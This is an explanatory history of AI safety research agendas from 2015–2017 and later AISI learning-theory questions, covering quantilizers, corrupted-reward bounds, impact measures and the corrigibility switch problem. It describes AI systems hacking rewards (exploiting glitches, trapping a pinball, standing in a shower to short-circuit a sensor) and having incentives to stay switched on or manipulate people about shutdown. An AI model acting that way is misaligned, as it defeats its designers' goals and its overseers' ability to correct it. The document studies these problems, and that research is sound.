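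## Which problems were posed as theorems, and what became of MIRI's programme

Each of the theorems since 2019 bounds a quantity, such as the number of questions asked, the reward lost or the probability of catastrophe. Many of the problems from 2015 and 2016 included no such quantity. The table lists all 13 problems from the two papers, along with three from Christiano's blog for which he said what he wanted to bound.

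| Problem | Source | Quantity to limit | Assumption | Next step proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions for an opaque predictor | Christiano | Bad days | Total loss is close to a good predictor's | Proof |
| Learning with catastrophes | Christiano | Catastrophes, then lost reward | An oracle recognizes catastrophes, and some policy always avoids them | Algorithm: adversarial training |
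| Handling errors with arguments | Christiano | Disputes a person must settle | Both AIs learn with low regret, and the judge rules correctly | Proof that regret can be low enough |
| Inductive ambiguity identification | MIRI | Questions, with no critical errors | A correct hypothesis is in the class | Proof under weaker assumptions |
| Robust human imitation | MIRI | Bad answers, in a sense still to be fixed | A second system can spot bad imitations | Definition and proof |
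| Informed oversight | MIRI, Christiano | None | The overseer is smarter than the system | Definition |
| Generalizable environmental goals | MIRI | None | One state that certainly meets the goal | Definition, then proof and experiment |
| Conservative concepts | MIRI | None | Examples reveal which features matter | Experiment, to help with definition |
| Impact measures | MIRI | None | A causal model separates intended effects from others | Definition |
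| Mild optimization | MIRI | Expected cost | A trusted distribution over actions | Proof, definition and experiment |
| Averting instrumental incentives | MIRI | None | None stated | Definition |
| Negative side effects | *Concrete Problems* | Incidental harm, not yet defined | A measure of change and a baseline | Experiment |
| Reward hacking | *Concrete Problems* | None | None stated | Experiment |
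| Scalable oversight | *Concrete Problems* | Requests for feedback | Cheap signals predict the true reward | Experiment |
| Safe exploration | *Concrete Problems* | Chance of irreversible harm | A way back, or smooth changes in safety | Experiment |
| Distributional shift | *Concrete Problems* | Error rate on new data | A known relation between old and new data | Experiment |

Taylor and colleagues said they would keep guarantees of zero significant mistakes in mind, but only two of their eight problems came with both a quantity and a theorem bounding it. These were inductive ambiguity identification, through KWIK learning, and mild optimization. For human imitation they wanted "some sort of statistical guarantee" without saying which. For the other five, researchers first had to work out what to prove. Amodei and colleagues planned experiments for all five of their problems, but could cite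 existing theorems for two.

### The authors' reasons

Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today" because they thought talk of superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative. They knew of impressive safety proofs, including a formal verification of the entire federal system for avoiding aircraft collisions, but wrote that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. Most earlier work on reward hacking had been theoretical, and they hoped experiments designed to provoke it would make the problem clearer.

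Taylor and colleagues doubted that success with weak systems would carry over to strong ones. An agent that learns from a video game's score may play as its designers intended only until it becomes capable enough to find a glitch. They therefore considered a solution unsatisfactory if it depended on the system not discovering some fact or strategy. They also ruled out methods that work in theory but require too many resources in practice, which would exclude KWIK learning for most large hypothesis classes.

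MIRI said the agendas differed in where they started. *Concrete Problems* started with the long-term problems most applicable to current systems, while MIRI's 2014 agenda started with the least understood ones. The machine learning agenda was somewhere in between.

Both groups drew on more than one method. For mild optimization, Taylor and colleagues proposed Atari-like games with deliberate glitches, to test which agents could score well without exploiting them. For conservative concepts, they suggested applying existing anomaly detection tools and studying where they failed. Amodei and colleagues hoped to "prevent or at least bound the incidental harm" from side effects, and wanted models that could estimate bounds on their own performance on new data. One of them, Steinhardt, had just proved a theorem about unsupervised risk estimation.

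Scalable oversight was the clearest case of a problem posed as an experiment. The agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. It can manage if it learns to use signals that are easier to obtain. A cleaning robot might find that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt does too. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes. The next step would be Atari games in which the agent had to work out that the number on the screen was its score. The researchers wanted learning to be nearly as fast as with full feedback, which can be measured without a theorem. The 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences came close to this proposal.

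### Quantilizers

Mild optimization had a theorem from the start, which Taylor had published in November 2015. She was concerned with goals that leave something out. For example, a system told to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash. Telling the system to stop at a result that is good enough may not solve the problem. If someone asks for at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan the system considers may be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, which would meet the target.

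Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution $D$ over actions that people trust, such as the plans a human trader might make, weighted by how likely each one is:

1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Keep the top share $q$ of the distribution, for example 1%.
3. Pick an action at random from that share, using the weights from $D$.

No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $D$. If $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution and $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, then

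$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

With $q$ = 1%, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If one human plan in a million would crash the market, the quantilizer has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing a crash. The chance is that high only if all the disastrous plans are among the top 1%. A system that always takes the highest-ranked plan has no such bound, since that plan may be disastrous.

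The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, or even what counts as harm, because the inequality holds for every cost function. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy that keeps costs within this limit. If another strategy made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as $D$ does, a cost that fell only on that action would exceed the limit. The best strategy therefore gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows, as a quantilizer does.

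A suitable $D$ is hard to find, because a random action from it must be safe and a random action from its top 1% must be likely to do the job. If only one human plan in a billion would cure Parkinson's disease, $q$ has to be about one in a billion, and the expected harm can then be a billion times as high as under $D$. Repeated decisions also increase the possible harm. If a system makes ten decisions with $q$ = 1% each time, and the harm depends on the whole combination, the expected harm can be $100^{10}$ times as high as under $D$.

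Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three tasks where the score was a poor guide to what the designers wanted. A simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary learner leaned forward until it fell over. In a pinball game, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced and scored indefinitely. In the third task, a car that earned reward for being far to the right stayed on a hill and never went to the finish line. The quantilizers, which learned from only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, came closer to what the designers wanted than the ordinary learners did on all three tasks.

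The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the demonstrations. They clearly improved on it only in the robot task, with $q$ = 1%, and were somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theorem applied only to pinball, so it did not predict where quantilizers would help most. The theorem requires an upper limit on how much better an action can be than its score indicates. Without such a limit, a set of human actions may look safe on average because the unmeasured benefits of some offset the unmeasured harm of others, and a quantilizer could choose only the harmful ones.

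### Bounds for reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues traced reward hacking to six causes. One was Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people use it as a target. For example, a cleaning robot might usually use more bleach when it cleans more successfully, but if its designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. The paper listed ten partial remedies and said a full solution would probably be very difficult. As an experiment, it proposed building simulated worlds with "delusion boxes", which let an agent distort its own perceptions, and looking for agents that still pursued the real goal.

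*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) showed why no bound could be proved without further assumptions. A robot might get the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot cannot tell whether the faulty reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

The proof pairs every world with a mirror world that looks exactly the same to the agent, but where a true reward of $r$, which lies between 0 and 1, becomes $1 - r$. The agent behaves identically in both, so its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to 1 per step. Therefore, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

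To get a positive result, Everitt and colleagues assumed a limit on the number of faulty states. That alone doesn't protect an agent that seeks the highest reward, since it may head straight for a faulty state and stay there. A version of Taylor's quantilizer does better. Suppose there are a million states and 1,000 of them are faulty. The agent visits them all, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least 0.968. Everitt and colleagues assumed that high rewards are common enough for at least about 31,600 states to qualify, so the agent's chance of picking a faulty one is at most about 3.2%. Its average regret per step is then at most

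$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{0.001}\right)^2 \approx 0.06.$$

The ordinary agents that Everitt and colleagues studied could have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions. But the quantilizer must be able to visit every state without falling into a trap, which safe exploration cannot assume. In this simple version, it must also be able to stay in any state, an assumption that they said typically fails in practice.

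They also showed that better feedback can remove the problem. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether showering is really so valuable. If at most $q$ states give false information, and the agent can learn about the shower from more than $2q$ states, a majority vote gives the right answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about the shower's reward only by being in the shower, so it has no information from other states to correct a faulty sensor.

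Both 2016 groups influenced a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, who credited Amodei and colleagues with arguing that corrupted rewards would affect systems much weaker than a superintelligence, and who took the idea of quantilizing from Taylor.

### Problems that lacked a definition

Work on side effects and impact measures lacked a definition of impact. Amodei and colleagues considered several. If an agent is penalized for every difference between the world's present and initial states, it will also try to stop other people from changing things. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing is better, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The result also depends on how the agent represents the world, because a spinning fan can count as unchanging or as constantly changing.

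Another candidate was empowerment, a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. A button that cuts off power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. A limit on empowerment would therefore permit enormous harm. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with a simple test in which an agent has to move a block through a room full of vases without being told to avoid them. The vases would be in different places each time so that the agent couldn't memorize a route.

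Taylor and colleagues pointed out that some large effects are the purpose of the task. Building someone a house should change that person's life. A system penalized for all its effects might build the house and then keep the owner out. They thought a causal model could help by exempting effects that follow from achieving the goal. The exemption would itself need exceptions, since the later collapse of a badly designed house is also a consequence of building it.

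The difficulty with environmental goals is that a system can produce all the right training signals without achieving the goal. In MIRI's example, a system has to put a sandwich in a room and learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. A printed picture, a rock of the right weight and a trick played on the person would produce the same signals.

Taylor and colleagues sketched a solution in which someone first puts a real sandwich in the room, and the system records the resulting state $G$. Every other state $S$ then gets the utility

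$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert^2,$$

where $\varphi(S)$ is a short list of numbers that helps the system predict what it will observe next. The printed picture should score badly, because moving the camera would reveal that it is only paper. But if the system unplugs its sensors and connects itself to a simulated room, its predictions may be identical to those for a real sandwich. The authors hoped to rule this out by requiring $\varphi$ to change slowly over time. Just before entering the simulation, the system could still have looked and found no sandwich, so its state then would be far from $G$, and a slow $\varphi$ could not jump from there to $G$ in one step. They had not formalized the idea. Learning theory could bound the system's errors in predicting observations, but in this case the predictions are perfect.

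The last problem on MIRI's list is that almost any goal gives a system incentives such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. An obvious fix is to reward the system for shutting down when people want it to, but this gives it a reason to make them want it to shut down. Making the system unsure of its goal, so that it defers to people, works only while it remains unsure. If it became confident that people value nothing but pleasure, it might try to put as many of them as possible on opiates.

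Taylor and colleagues wanted a way for people to switch a system from one objective to another. The system should have no incentive to cause or prevent the switch, should preserve its ability to be switched, and should have reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switching mechanism. They knew of no design that met all three conditions, so there was not yet a candidate to prove anything about.

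### The end of MIRI's programme

In July 2016 MIRI promised to spend about half its time on the new agenda. By the following spring its plans had changed. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence might arrive sooner than they had expected. They planned to spend the year on new exploratory research, which they would keep private at least until late 2017 in case it helped speed up AI development.

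In the update, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, scored progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI classed most work on the machine learning agenda as either error tolerance or value specification. Soares had predicted a 3 for each in 2016, but they got a 1 and a 2, and he predicted a 1 for both in 2017. Logical uncertainty, a topic from the older agenda, got a 5 in 2016. With its new timelines, MIRI put more weight on scenarios in which advanced AI resembles current systems, which might have been expected to favor the machine learning agenda. But Taylor and two colleagues were already working on a different problem, the possibility that an ideal predictor such as Solomonoff induction could give rise to misaligned subagents. This is close to Christiano's worry about hypotheses with goals of their own.

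Taylor explained her decision to stop in a 2017 personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. "AAMLS" abbreviates the title of the 2016 paper. She was officially the lead researcher but had mostly worked on other things, including logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

She assessed progress separately on only one problem, inductive ambiguity identification. Her work on it with Carey now seemed to her "like a dead end", though she was not very confident of this. She and her colleagues understood many of the other problems slightly better, but this understanding was still vague and had led to no concrete progress.

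Her main explanation was that the problems were very hard. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong intuition that progress was possible. Researchers had more reason to expect progress on the older agenda. Before logical induction, for example, they already had grounds to think that some method would work in the limit. The new agenda also took on the whole alignment problem, including how to specify goals, which made its difficulties harder to avoid.

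Taylor also preferred theory to experiments, but the problems turned out to be a poor fit for pure theory because it was unclear what would count as a solution. She doubted that the problem of environmental goals, in particular, had a recognizable mathematical statement. For the most important problems, she found it hard to say what the premises or conclusions of a satisfying proof would be. She concluded that these problems were philosophically as well as mathematically hard, and that formalizing the current way of thinking about them would fail.

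This is strong evidence about why the agenda stalled, since she led it, but it doesn't show that the problems were hopeless. She spent little time on them, and hardly anyone tried the experiments the agenda also proposed. She still recommended the paper to newcomers. She also criticized the other agendas, including *Concrete Problems* and Christiano's, because she thought each either contained "impossible" problems or ignored large parts of AI safety.

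Rob Bensinger of MIRI later agreed with an outside commenter's impression that MIRI had done little work on the agenda because key researchers left. He added that the remaining researchers still looked at the problems periodically but mostly didn't find them tractable enough to focus on heavily. He also rejected the idea that the agenda was about aligning systems built entirely with known methods, saying it assumed that alignment would require deep new insights into intelligence, even if advanced AI descended from current machine learning.

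### Learning theory at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now lists learning theory among the research priorities of its Alignment Project. AISI's *Learning Theory* contains 59 numbered questions, some with several parts, in eight areas. Its stated aim is to understand how training dynamics and inductive biases shape generalization. Inductive biases are what lead a network to learn one rule rather than another when both fit its training data, such as sorting by tank type or by brightness.

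In many of the questions, AISI asks for a scientific theory of how networks learn. For instance, it asks whether a few large-scale variables could predict the outcome of a training run, and whether some abilities can develop only early in training. It doesn't ask for a worst-case bound in any of the nine questions on training dynamics. By a rough count, a quarter of all the questions ask for a bound or other formal guarantee, mostly in the areas on oversight, robustness and reward hacking.

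Several of these are close to problems from 2016:

- AISI notes that training on a system's current decisions bounds only its average regret, so single errors could still occur. It asks for ways to let a system decline unsafe or uncertain cases while the overseer learns as much as possible and total regret stays bounded. MIRI had looked to KWIK learning for something similar.
- Another question is whether regret can grow more slowly than time even when the world contains irreversible traps and the true environment is outside the learner's hypothesis class. That would remove two assumptions that appear in many of the existing theorems.
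- AISI also asks how much harm a system's mistakes could do, from a typo in a hospital note to an overdose, given a limit on an adversary's power.

The most striking parallel is with environmental goals, because AISI states mathematically what Taylor thought might have no mathematical statement. The world has a hidden state, and a true reward $R^*$ depends on that state. The agent sees only its observations and perhaps a few human judgments. AISI asks under what conditions these data determine $R^*$, and how many the agent would need. If they don't determine it, the agent might still find a lower and an upper limit,

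$$\underline{R} \le R^* \le \overline{R},$$

that are close enough together to rule out catastrophic actions. This does not solve the sandwich problem, since someone still has to say which hidden states matter. But it gives researchers something to prove or refute.

AISI cites Kosoy repeatedly and refers to later work by Christiano, including a 2021 piece about settings where even one error could cause large-scale harm. It does not cite either of the 2016 papers or the work on KWIK learning. The influence of Kosoy's work and Christiano's later work is therefore documented, but the similarity to MIRI's agenda may be a coincidence, since anyone who wants an AI system to care about a sandwich and not a picture of one will run into much the same problem. AISI does recommend a paper from MIRI's older programme, the 2016 paper on logical induction, which is the work that had drawn Taylor away from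 the machine learning agenda.
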